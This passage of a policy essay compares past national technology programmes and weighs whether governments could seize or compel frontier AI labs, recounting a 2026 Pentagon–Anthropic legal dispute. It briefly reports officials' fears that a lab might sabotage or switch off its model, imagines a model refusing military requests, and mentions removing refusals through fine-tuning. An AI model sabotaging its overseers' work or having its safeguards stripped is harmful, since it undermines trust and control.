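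Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics judge Japan's Fifth Generation computer project by the wrong goal, because it was meant as basic research for the world's benefit and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. Other governments did not see it that way at the start, and the project's own head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, spoke in 1992 of having failed to achieve "such grand goals". The project was probably a reasonable use of about $42 million a year as basic research, but it failed as an attempt to lead the computer industry.

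### Why Strategic Computing came apart

DARPA tried to advance a whole field at once. Better chips would make faster parallel computers possible, the computers would run better AI, and the AI would go into three military products: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic co-pilot for the air force and a battle-planning system for the navy. The plan could work only if each layer connected with the next.

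AI was the weak part of the programme. DARPA relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. These worked for narrow jobs, but nobody built a general one that could take on new jobs without custom work. Computer vision also fell short. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the co-pilot, but the navy got two planning systems it could use.

The programme's managers also disagreed about its aims. Robert Kahn, who conceived it, wanted to follow the research wherever it led. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted products delivered by set dates, because Congress and the armed services would pay for those. The published plan included both ideas without reconciling them. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who had joined to carry out the plan, all left within months of one another in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none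 of which lasted long. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 then hit the programme especially hard, because President Reagan protected his missile-defence project from them.

DARPA eventually gave up on machine intelligence and redirected the work towards very fast computers for scientific calculation. It never gave Congress a proper account of the change. Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress require a review after any programme of this size. Such a review would also make sense for a national AI project, because its managers would have strong reasons to redefine success if they could not meet the original goal.

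The programme still produced useful results. Its speech-recognition and language software met or exceeded the targets set in 1983. DARPA's MOSIS service, which predated the programme, let university researchers have their own chip designs made and trained many of them in the process. A logistics program called DART is said to have been so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that it justified everything DARPA spent on AI during the period. That claim is hard to check and comes from people with a stake in it.

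*Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that calling the programme a failure is misleading, because it mixed research with development, its aims had to change as engineers learned what was possible, and new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. This is a fair defence of the research, but a less convincing one of the central promise DARPA made to get the money.

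The book's evidence has gaps. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its funding before the authors finished, and it never gave them full access to its files. The authors found no sign of a cover-up and got many of their best documents from former employees' attics and garages. But they relied heavily on interviews with people who were proud of their work and reluctant to criticise one another.

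### Picking companies

Strategic Computing also shows what can happen when officials choose which firms to back. DARPA's money helped a start-up called Thinking Machines build computers with thousands of processors when many engineers doubted that such machines had a future. The machines worked, but they were very hard to program. According to Issues in Science and Technology, 90% of them went to federal agencies or defence contractors. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and some people thought DARPA's support had shielded it from ordinary customers for too long. Intel, which DARPA also supported, had plenty of other business and could better absorb a disappointing project.

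Two DARPA officials lost their jobs over which companies they funded. The White House removed Craig Fields as the agency's director in 1990, after he funded an American firm that was also talking to Japanese investors, and the firm's competitors complained. Stephen Squires, who ran the agency's computing office, left his post in 1993, after critics in Congress and elsewhere accused him of favouring Thinking Machines and Intel. Public managers who back a few companies will look biased, but spreading the money evenly may leave every company with too little.

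All this supports the libertarian argument about discovery by competition, but less strongly than it first appears to, because private investors believed in expert systems too. DARPA supported two expert-systems companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, and both shrank back into their original niches. Today's AI descends mainly from neural networks, which attracted some interest within Strategic Computing in the late 1980s before falling out of favour there. Officials, most of the experts who advised them, and the market all picked the wrong approach to AI, but companies were free to drop it sooner.

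### Why Alvey produced few products

Britain tried to design a programme that industry would use. The government's advisers had proposed that the state pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects. The minister replied that companies paying only 10% wouldn't be committed enough and that the research might drift away from what industry needed, so the state would pay half (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1983). Companies shared "pre-competitive" research, meaning work that came before any particular product. The main subjects included AI ("intelligent knowledge-based systems"), software engineering and advanced chips (Hansard 1988).

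The evaluators found that the Alvey programme's benefits outweighed its costs for the great majority of academic teams and about three-quarters of the industrial ones. The programme built up the research community in important areas, and in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*, Stansell credits it with luring leading scientists back. Companies learned from the universities they worked with but shared much less with each other, and small firms sometimes found that collaboration was not worthwhile.

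Brian Oakley, who directed the Alvey programme from 1983 to 1987, acknowledged that it had led to few commercially successful products. In *Look Back in Alvey*, he puts much of the blame on high interest rates, which discouraged British companies from investing in the programme's findings. A former director would naturally look for outside causes, but the evaluators reached a similar conclusion. They called support for this kind of research "a necessary but insufficient means" of making an industry competitive.

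The American and British programmes were partly reactions to the Japanese one, so the three cases are not separate tests of separate ideas. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* says that government delegations left the project's launch conference convinced that Japan had a fundamentally better way to organise industrial research. Their governments copied some of the project's technical bets as well as its organisation.

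### Catching up with a known target

Japan had better results in the mid-1970s, when its government brought rival electronics companies together to catch up with American chipmakers. Cunningham and Gök report research that attributes the project's success to a clear focus on one industry and to companies that were willing to cooperate. It also helped that American firms had already shown what a good chip looked like, an example the Fifth Generation engineers did not have.

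Even in Japan, the benefits of joint research were modest. Studies of the country's research consortia found a small positive link between government support and how much the companies innovated, and the companies didn't think the consortia were critical to their competitive position. A consortium's design seemed to matter more than how much officials spent on it.

South Korea imitated these policies 15 to 20 years later and did worse. Its big family-controlled conglomerates did similar things, so they had little to gain from sharing, and they distrusted both their rivals and the government. Korea's current AI project avoids part of this problem because its teams compete and don't have to share what they know. It also has the advantage of aiming for a level of performance that others have already reached. But a team may need a year to reach 95% of the performance of today's best model, and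 by then the best model will have improved.

### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo had

People who want a national AI project usually point to the Manhattan Project, which built an atomic bomb in about three years, and to Apollo, which landed people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy asked for it. They seldom mention Alvey. Both projects had enormous budgets and staffs. The Manhattan Project employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, mostly to build and run factories, and Apollo employed about 400,000. These two projects are the best evidence that a democratic government can direct the development of a technology nobody has built before.

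The Manhattan Project had to build a working atomic bomb, and Apollo had to land people on the Moon. Because these goals were clear and fixed, both programmes could change their methods without losing sight of them. In 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos found that their first design for a plutonium bomb wouldn't work, and they reorganised the laboratory within weeks around a different one. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme also changed course, but its managers couldn't agree on what would count as success.

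A fixed target also makes the work easier to divide. Roland and Shiman note that the Apollo spacecraft had more than seven million parts, all of which had to be compatible. Apollo's engineers could specify in advance what most of those parts had to do. DARPA was trying to fit together parts that researchers hadn't yet invented, and Roland and Shiman conclude that a programme at that stage should develop a broad range of capabilities and leave others to combine them.

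The US government was the only customer for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. It wanted an atomic bomb from one and a Moon landing from the other, and it cared much more about speed than price. An AI lab has millions of customers who want different things, and it learns from how they use its models. A state project that built AI only for the armed forces would find it easier to decide what to build, but it would lose most of that information and all of the revenue from commercial customers.

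No company competed with the Manhattan Project for nuclear physicists, because there was no private market for atomic bombs. Apollo's engineers could have worked on airliners or missiles, but an American who wanted to send people to the Moon had to work for the programme or one of its suppliers. Today, an AI researcher who wants to build the most capable model in the world can do so at several private labs, which pay far more than the government does.

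Both programmes relied on outside contractors. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. NASA paid contractors to do most of the work on Apollo. A government could hire AI labs in the same way, but they would have competing products to protect, whereas DuPont had no bomb business. If OpenAI lent its best engineers to a state project, it would have fewer of them to improve ChatGPT, and it might worry that the project would pass its methods on to Anthropic.

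In one respect, frontier AI today is closer to the bomb than to Strategic Computing. When the army took over the bomb programme in 1942, physicists had good reason to think that a bomb was possible, whereas DARPA only hoped that expert systems would become general. AI developers already have a method that works, and they know that more compute usually improves the result. So a government could set a fixed target, such as a training run of a given size, as Berg and Ho's estimate for a national project does.

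Even so, an official couldn't honestly tell Congress how good the finished model would be, because the size of a training run only measures how much computing power it uses. A huge run with poor data and methods could produce a worse model than a smaller run at a private lab.

### Public language models so far

Several public bodies have funded their own large language models. In 2022, an international group of researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (weights). They trained it on about 366 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so BLOOM's training compute was about 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion, or 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

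The table compares each of four public models with the largest known company training run from around the same time. The figures are estimates, and the gaps are rounded.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest company run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (France, 2022) | 176 billion | 4 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (Google's PaLM) | 6 times |
| Falcon 180B (Abu Dhabi, 2023) | 180 billion | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ (OpenAI's GPT-4) | 5 times |
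| ALIA-40B (Spain, 2025) | 40 billion | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 200 times |
| Apertus (Switzerland, 2025) | 70 billion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 65 times |

Falcon is the only one of the four that came close to aiming at the frontier. A research institute owned by the Abu Dhabi government trained it on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon, and its developers placed it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Falcon shows that a government with money can get near the frontier quickly by renting machines and hiring a good team. Staying there is harder. The institute's next models were much smaller, while the leading companies moved on to training runs many times the size of GPT-4's.

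The other three had different aims. More than a thousand researchers, mostly volunteers, worked on BLOOM to give outsiders an open model of about GPT-3's size that handled dozens of languages. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center built ALIA to work well in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician, as well as other European languages. The Swiss team built Apertus so that anyone could inspect its data and methods. In the team's own tests, the first version roughly matched Llama 3.1, which Meta had released 14 months earlier, on general language tasks but did less well at maths and code.

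These models trailed the best companies' models. It would be unfair to call them failures for that, but they don't show that public institutions can lead. Compute also explains only part of the gap. Developers have learned to get more from each unit of compute since 2022, so a model trained with a sixty-fifth of the compute may be much closer in capability than that ratio suggests.

### Programmes under way

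None of the main current programmes in the United States or Europe is meant to build the world's best general-purpose model. The Genesis Mission gives scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories AI tools, data and computing for subjects such as fusion and new materials. It depends on private labs and chipmakers for much of its technology. Trump's order set a 270-day deadline, which fell in August 2026, for a first working demonstration on at least one scientific problem. The mission should be judged by its discoveries in those subjects, and a year is too short to expect many.

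The National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation has run as a pilot since January 2024, gives academics access to computing, data and models that they couldn't otherwise afford. Several hundred research projects have used it, which is a real achievement for a small programme, and it may slow the movement of AI research out of universities. But it divides its computing time among those projects, whereas training a frontier model requires an enormous amount of computing for a single run.

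The EU's "AI factories" are similar. They add AI chips and expert help to public supercomputing centres, so that researchers and small companies can train and adapt models there. The European Commission's 2025 plan for "gigafactories" is more ambitious, with up to five sites of about 100,000 advanced chips each. Each would have been among the largest in the world when the Commission announced the plan, but would have less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. In July 2026 Kalash described the EU as still raising capital for the gigafactories, so they have no models to judge yet.

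India has put about $1.25 billion over five years into its IndiaAI Mission, which offers subsidised chips to start-ups and researchers. In 2025 it chose Sarvam to build a national language model and promised the company about 4,000 chips for six months. In February 2026 Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, aimed more at Indian languages and low running costs than at beating OpenAI. For Kalash, the government's reported stake in Sarvam matters because of the principle that the public can ask for part of the value when public compute helps create a valuable model.

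South Korea's project is the closest thing to a test of whether a democratic government can direct companies towards the frontier. Its teams have produced strong models with few chips, so the companies are evidently capable. The government has had more trouble deciding what it wants from them, as shown when it dropped Motif and then reconsidered the final round.

### China and state steering

China's best AI models come mostly from companies rather than state laboratories, which suggests that a government's power over companies is not enough for it to lead in AI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which had bought many of DeepSeek's chips for its own trading research. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's on several tests, about four months after OpenAI had shown its first.

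The state did have an early success. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The institute didn't stay at the frontier, but people who had worked on WuDao went on to lead start-ups such as Zhipu and Moonshot. Much as in the 1980s, the public programme probably contributed most through the people who worked on it.

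The Chinese government has been involved in these companies' development. The Cairo Review reports that the government has pushed large state-owned firms to invest in computing, join industry groups and support open-source AI. China's latest five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services, compute leasing and national systems for evaluating models. Some of the companies also have state investors. A Chinese lab may therefore be private in that its founders run it, while the state supplies some of its money, machines and customers.

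Too much steering could slow the labs down. The leading companies need good engineers, foreign research contacts and room to try things that may not work, and a lab that spent its time on official reports could fall behind even with plenty of public compute. Chinese policymakers seem to recognise this, since their policy documents mention better pay for researchers and easier movement between companies and institutes. Steering may already have slowed DeepSeek. In August 2025 the press reported that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems forced it back to Nvidia's and delayed the release. DeepSeek didn't confirm this.

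The Cairo Review suggests that if Beijing could no longer steer a private lab, it would first try tighter licensing, closer party supervision and control over the lab's computing. It might go as far as taking over the lab if the company became indispensable and resisted instructions, or in a war over Taiwan. Chinese officials have much more legal freedom to run AI labs than American officials do, but so far they have chosen not to. They may have concluded that private companies do it better. That would be fairly strong evidence for private development, because the Chinese government has no principled objection to state ownership.

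The effect of state steering is harder to judge, because nobody can observe how Chinese labs would have done without industrial policy. They have had subsidies, a large home market and excellent graduates, but have also faced American restrictions on chips and political limits on what their models may output. Some of their progress may come from copying American models, as the House committee claims.

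### What so few cases can't show

The record contains perhaps a dozen programmes with very different aims. The two great successes were chosen for comparison because they succeeded. Research funding also tends to produce a few large results and many small ones. Cunningham and Gök report that 8% of participations in Eureka, a European programme for joint industrial research, accounted for 70% of the economic effects. When results are this uneven, three or four disappointing programmes are weak evidence of how the next one will perform.

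The public record may omit secret programmes entirely. An intelligence agency could have trained capable models for its own use without publishing anything about them, although a machine on the scale of Colossus 2 would be difficult to hide.

As of early December 2026, no democracy was known to have funded a frontier model on the scale of the leading companies' models. BLOOM used about a sixth of the compute of the largest known company training run of its time, and Falcon used about a fifth. The Spanish and Swiss models of 2025 used less than a fiftieth. These small programmes show that public institutions can train competent models, while the programmes of the 1980s show how easily officials can commit to the wrong technology or lose track of what they wanted. But this record doesn't show what a government would get if it spent $130 billion a year and hired a team that had already built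 a frontier model.

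## Whether a state could take over a lab and keep it working

A government that wants a team experienced in building frontier models could take over a lab that has one. It would need the legal power to do so, and the team would have to keep working afterwards. No US law gives the president a general power to seize a company, but several laws let him put heavy pressure on one. In 2026 the Trump administration used a supply-chain blacklist and export controls against Anthropic, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act as well.

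### The Defense Production Act

A company that receives a priority order under the Act has to fill it before its other orders, and its other customers can't sue over the delay. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, which for AI could mean chips or data-centre space. The government pays for what it orders, and the company's owners and managers stay in place. The original 1950 Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

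*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, an engineer who spent several years at a frontier lab, says that presidents have mostly used the Act for physical goods such as steel, medical supplies and minerals. How far the Act applies to an AI model depends on what the government orders. The easiest case is a model the lab already sells. For example, Anthropic might have to supply Claude, its main model, to the army before supplying it to a bank.

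It is less clear whether the government could order the same model without the lab's limits on its use. Commerce Department rules let a company turn down an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its ban on autonomous weapons is one of those terms, and officials could reply that the rule is about terms such as price and payment.

The government's legal case would be weakest if it ordered a lab to retrain a model so that it stopped refusing military requests. The lab doesn't sell that model, and the same rules let a company decline orders for things it doesn't supply. jhallard adds that officials couldn't specify the product properly, because nobody fully understands how a model's abilities relate to the values trained into it. A lab could also claim that choosing how its model answers is speech, which the First Amendment protects. The rules also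 exempt some items that a company makes only for its own use, which might include an unreleased internal model. The administration could rewrite the rules, but only Congress could change the Act.

### Emergency powers and export controls

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He could use the Act to cut a lab off from foreign investors or customers, but not to confiscate a company that Americans own. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A lab might claim the same exception for its model's output. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs, so the courts are willing to read its broad wording narrowly.

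Export controls are quicker to use. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a technology leaves the country or is shared with a foreign national inside it (a "deemed export"). It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without declaring an emergency or publishing a general rule. Congress also exempted most such decisions from the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court. The department can therefore take a model off the market in an afternoon, but it can't use export controls to make a lab hand over the model or build a better one.

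### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out most of the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026, the company's policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

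In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pentagon officials thought Anthropic, a supplier, was claiming a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

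Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a threat.

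Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He didn't use the Defense Production Act.

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive computer systems. Congress passed section 3252, one of the two laws Hegseth used, because it feared that adversaries would sabotage military equipment. Lawfare, a website on national-security law, explains that the secretary must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. Lawfare also found no apparent legal basis for Trump's government-wide ban.

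In court, the government claimed much less power than Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The lawyers said contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national-security system, unless the Pentagon told them not to by some other means. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

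### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth's formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Lin blocked the ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. The other designation rested on a different law, so Anthropic had to challenge it separately in the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused to suspend it in April. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

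On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, had denied it a fair process and had misused section 3252. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the department's lawyers argued that the company might sabotage the next version. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which the ruling allows the Pentagon to do.

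The appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions but said its motives didn't matter under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law didn't cover Anthropic's conduct, which she described as "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

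Henderson has the better argument about saboteurs, because they don't normally announce their plans. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could expose any of them to a blacklist. Anthropic makes a similar point in its request for a rehearing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company filed the request on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

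So in late November, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors did for it, but other agencies were free to use Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. It also cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but the company still went on to have a record stock-market listing.

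### The Fable 5 restriction

The Commerce Department got its way much faster with the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it on Friday, June 12, in a letter to Amodei. The letter required a licence for any foreign national's access and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick gave no reason but cited rules on civilian technology that a hostile military could use for intelligence.

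National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. American citizens could still legally use both models. But a request to Fable 5 could come through another company's software without identifying the user, so it was hard to block foreigners without blocking everyone.

Lutnick signed the letter, but it is unclear who made the decision. The Cairo Review suggests that several agencies took part, probably including the NSA, and improvised the process with White House officials and the companies. The main evidence seems to have been Amazon's warning about the safeguards. The government published no details, and Anthropic said it had received no detailed written explanation.

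The two sides also disagreed about what the problem was. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerability and said it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that the same standard would stop every lab from releasing new models. Its engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on the Monday. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, following a review of its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

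Outsiders can't tell whether the flaw was serious enough to justify the order. Anthropic repaired its relations with the department by talking rather than suing. That was probably sensible, because a lawsuit could easily have taken longer than 18 days and export law gave the company few grounds to win.

### Seizing a company

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Court held that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

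*Youngstown* would be a serious obstacle to a president who tried to seize a lab on his own authority, but it offers less protection against milder measures. Anthropic cited it against Trump's order to federal agencies and lost that part of the case because Judge Lin wasn't convinced that the president had clearly exceeded his powers by telling agencies what to stop using.

One old seizure power survives in a section of the 1948 draft law, which lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. Congress had factories and mines in mind. A lab would argue that its offices aren't a plant and that a model isn't one of the "articles or materials" the law covers. Congress could settle the matter with a new law, perhaps within days of a frightening enough attack.

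Even if a law authorized the takeover, the government would have to pay the lab's owners. The Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property for public use "without just compensation", which normally means market value. After the army took over a laundry in the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as for the use of the building. The Court has also treated trade secrets as property, so a government that copied a lab's weights without taking over the company would probably owe compensation. An owner who hasn't been paid yet usually can't stop a lawful taking and has to sue for the money afterwards.

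### What OpenAI would cost

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The table compares that valuation with the roughly $1.85 trillion in federal discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. About half of that spending goes to defence. The last row adds the kind of premium buyers often pay to persuade shareholders to sell.

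| What the government takes | Price | Share of a year's discretionary spending |
|---|---|---|
| Just over half the shares | $700 billion | 38% |
| The whole company | $1.4 trillion | 76% |
| The whole company, at a 30% premium | $1.82 trillion | 98% |

The government would borrow the $1.4 trillion needed to buy OpenAI rather than take it from a single year's budget. At 4.5% interest, the debt would cost $63 billion a year, about half of what a modern Manhattan Project would spend at its peak. The government would also own a valuable company, so its loss would depend on how much of that value OpenAI kept. If half of it disappeared because researchers and customers left, taxpayers would be $700 billion poorer.

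A president might threaten a lab to lower its price and then buy it. Courts try to prevent this by ignoring changes in value caused by the government's own plan to take the property. Those changes are harder to isolate for an AI company than for a plot of land, because the company's shares can move by 10% in a day for many reasons.

### Weights without the people who made them

The Pentagon already had something close to what it would get by seizing a model's weights. The military's version of Claude doesn't change once installed, and Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or see what officials ask it. Replacing it means training a new model, which the department couldn't do itself, so its lawyers ended up worrying about that new model.

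jhallard calls a seized model a "depreciating asset". It would fall behind the best closed models within about three months, and within a year it might be worse than what skilled hobbyists could run at home. These are an engineer's estimates rather than measurements. But jhallard also put the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months in early 2026, and the Pentagon's court fight with Anthropic has already lasted longer than that.

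To keep its lead, the state would have to keep the lab's research going. It would get the code, the data and the records of old experiments, which hold a lot of what the lab knows. But a new team couldn't learn from these which of many possible faults to suspect when a training run goes wrong. Researchers also often can't explain why an experiment worked, so the reason wouldn't be in the records. Hiring leading researchers isn't always enough either. jhallard points out that Meta had recruited them from its rivals at enormous cost and, in early 2026, still hadn't caught up with those rivals.

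The US government could seize a lab's building, but the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, prevents it from making researchers work there. California doesn't enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. Researchers who left couldn't take documents, but they would still have what they remembered.

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how quickly a lab could lose its workforce. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Microsoft was ready to hire them and they had a share sale at stake. Without those incentives, they might have been less united against a government takeover. Some would have stayed to serve their country, or because the state had the biggest computers.

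jhallard imagines a slower decline. Under a government order to retrain its model, a lab's staff stop working late and start to document everything in case someone blames them. Three or four important people leave within a month, and their managers spend the next few months reorganising. Officials get the model they asked for and don't notice that the next one is late. This is a thought experiment and nobody has seen it happen, but it is more plausible than a mass walkout. A government that counted only resignations would miss most of the damage.

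Taking over every American lab at once would leave researchers with fewer other places to work, though some would move abroad and others could afford to stop working. If the takeover went badly, it would also put the whole country's AI development at risk.

### Railways, bombs and bailouts

Past takeovers went best when the valuable workers and equipment couldn't leave. President Wilson took control of the railways at the end of December 1917, when wartime traffic had jammed them, using powers Congress had granted the year before. The government guaranteed owners their average income from the three years to June 1917, raised wages and left experienced railwaymen to run the trains. It returned the lines in March 1920, after losses of more than $1 billion. The trains kept running, partly because drivers who disliked the government had no other major railway to join and locomotives from 1917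 were still useful in 1920.

The bomb programme already belonged to the state when the Atomic Energy Commission took it over under a 1946 law, so this wasn't a seizure of a private industry. But it shows what happens when staff leave. Many scientists had gone home after the war, and when the commissioners took charge in 1947 they found hardly any bombs ready for use and few people trained to assemble them. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos recovered and tested improved designs in 1948. It had time because no other country yet had the bomb. A frontier lab that lost a year would probably fall behind several competitors.

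American weapons makers later lost some of this knowledge even though the state was in charge throughout. They stopped making a warhead material code-named Fogbank around 1989 and struggled to produce it again in the 2000s. Engineers eventually worked out that the old process had depended on an impurity whose importance the original team hadn't recognized.

The rescues of 2008 and 2009 were takeovers of failing firms that needed the money. The US government got almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for an $85 billion loan. A judge later found that the government had no legal right to demand the shares, but awarded the old shareholders nothing because their stock would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court threw out the case on other grounds. OpenAI's shareholders would have a much better claim to be paid.

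AIG also needed to keep the people who understood its disastrous trades. In March 2009 it paid them about $165 million in retention bonuses, and the House of Representatives voted to tax such bonuses at 90%. Keeping AI researchers at a state-owned lab would take far more money, and voters might object just as much.

General Motors did better under a government that owned 61% of it. The Obama administration forced out the chief executive but mostly left the new managers to run the company, which kept making cars and returned to profit. Taxpayers lost about $11 billion. A government that took over a healthy lab would do well to copy this restraint and leave pay, research and daily management alone. It would then have a good chance of keeping the staff, though it would have less of the control it wanted from the takeover.

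### When AI does more of the research

Staff departures matter less if the lab's own AI can do the work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervised the work.

Suppose half of a lab's staff resign after a takeover. If people did all the work, output would fall by half. If AI did a quarter of the work, output would fall to 62.5% of its previous level, and if AI did 80%, it would fall only to 90%. This assumes that the AI works just as well with half as many people to direct it, which is optimistic, because the staff who left might include the only people who can tell a good research idea from a bad one.

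The AI might also refuse some of the work. In jhallard's scenario, a government gets the latest Claude without any contractual limits, but the model refuses requests connected with automated killing. Researchers have often removed such refusals from open-weight models with a little extra training. Doing this to a frontier model without making it worse would take skill, and the people with that skill might have just left.

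More automation would still make a takeover more likely to work, because more of the lab's ability would be in the weights and computers that a state can seize. Governments might therefore become more interested in taking over labs as the labs became more powerful. But competitors would have the same kind of AI and could hire the researchers who left.

### Britain's wider powers

The British Parliament can nationalise a company with an ordinary Act. In February 2008 it took three days to pass the law that nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock. An independent valuer decided that the shareholders should get nothing, because their shares would have been worthless without public support, and the courts upheld the terms. On a single Saturday in April 2025, Parliament passed a law that let ministers direct a steelworks and take charge of it if the owner didn't cooperate.

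Ministers can also make emergency regulations to requisition property, with or without compensation, though the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. The European Convention on Human Rights protects owners, but less strictly than the Fifth Amendment does. In 1986 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain could pay less than full market value when it nationalised an industry.

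Britain could use these powers on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. It would get the offices and the employment contracts, but Google could keep most of the chips and copies of the weights in its American data centres. Google could also offer the researchers jobs in California. Britain can take over a lab more easily than the United States can, but it would probably have more trouble keeping the lab working.

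## Whether state control would be safer

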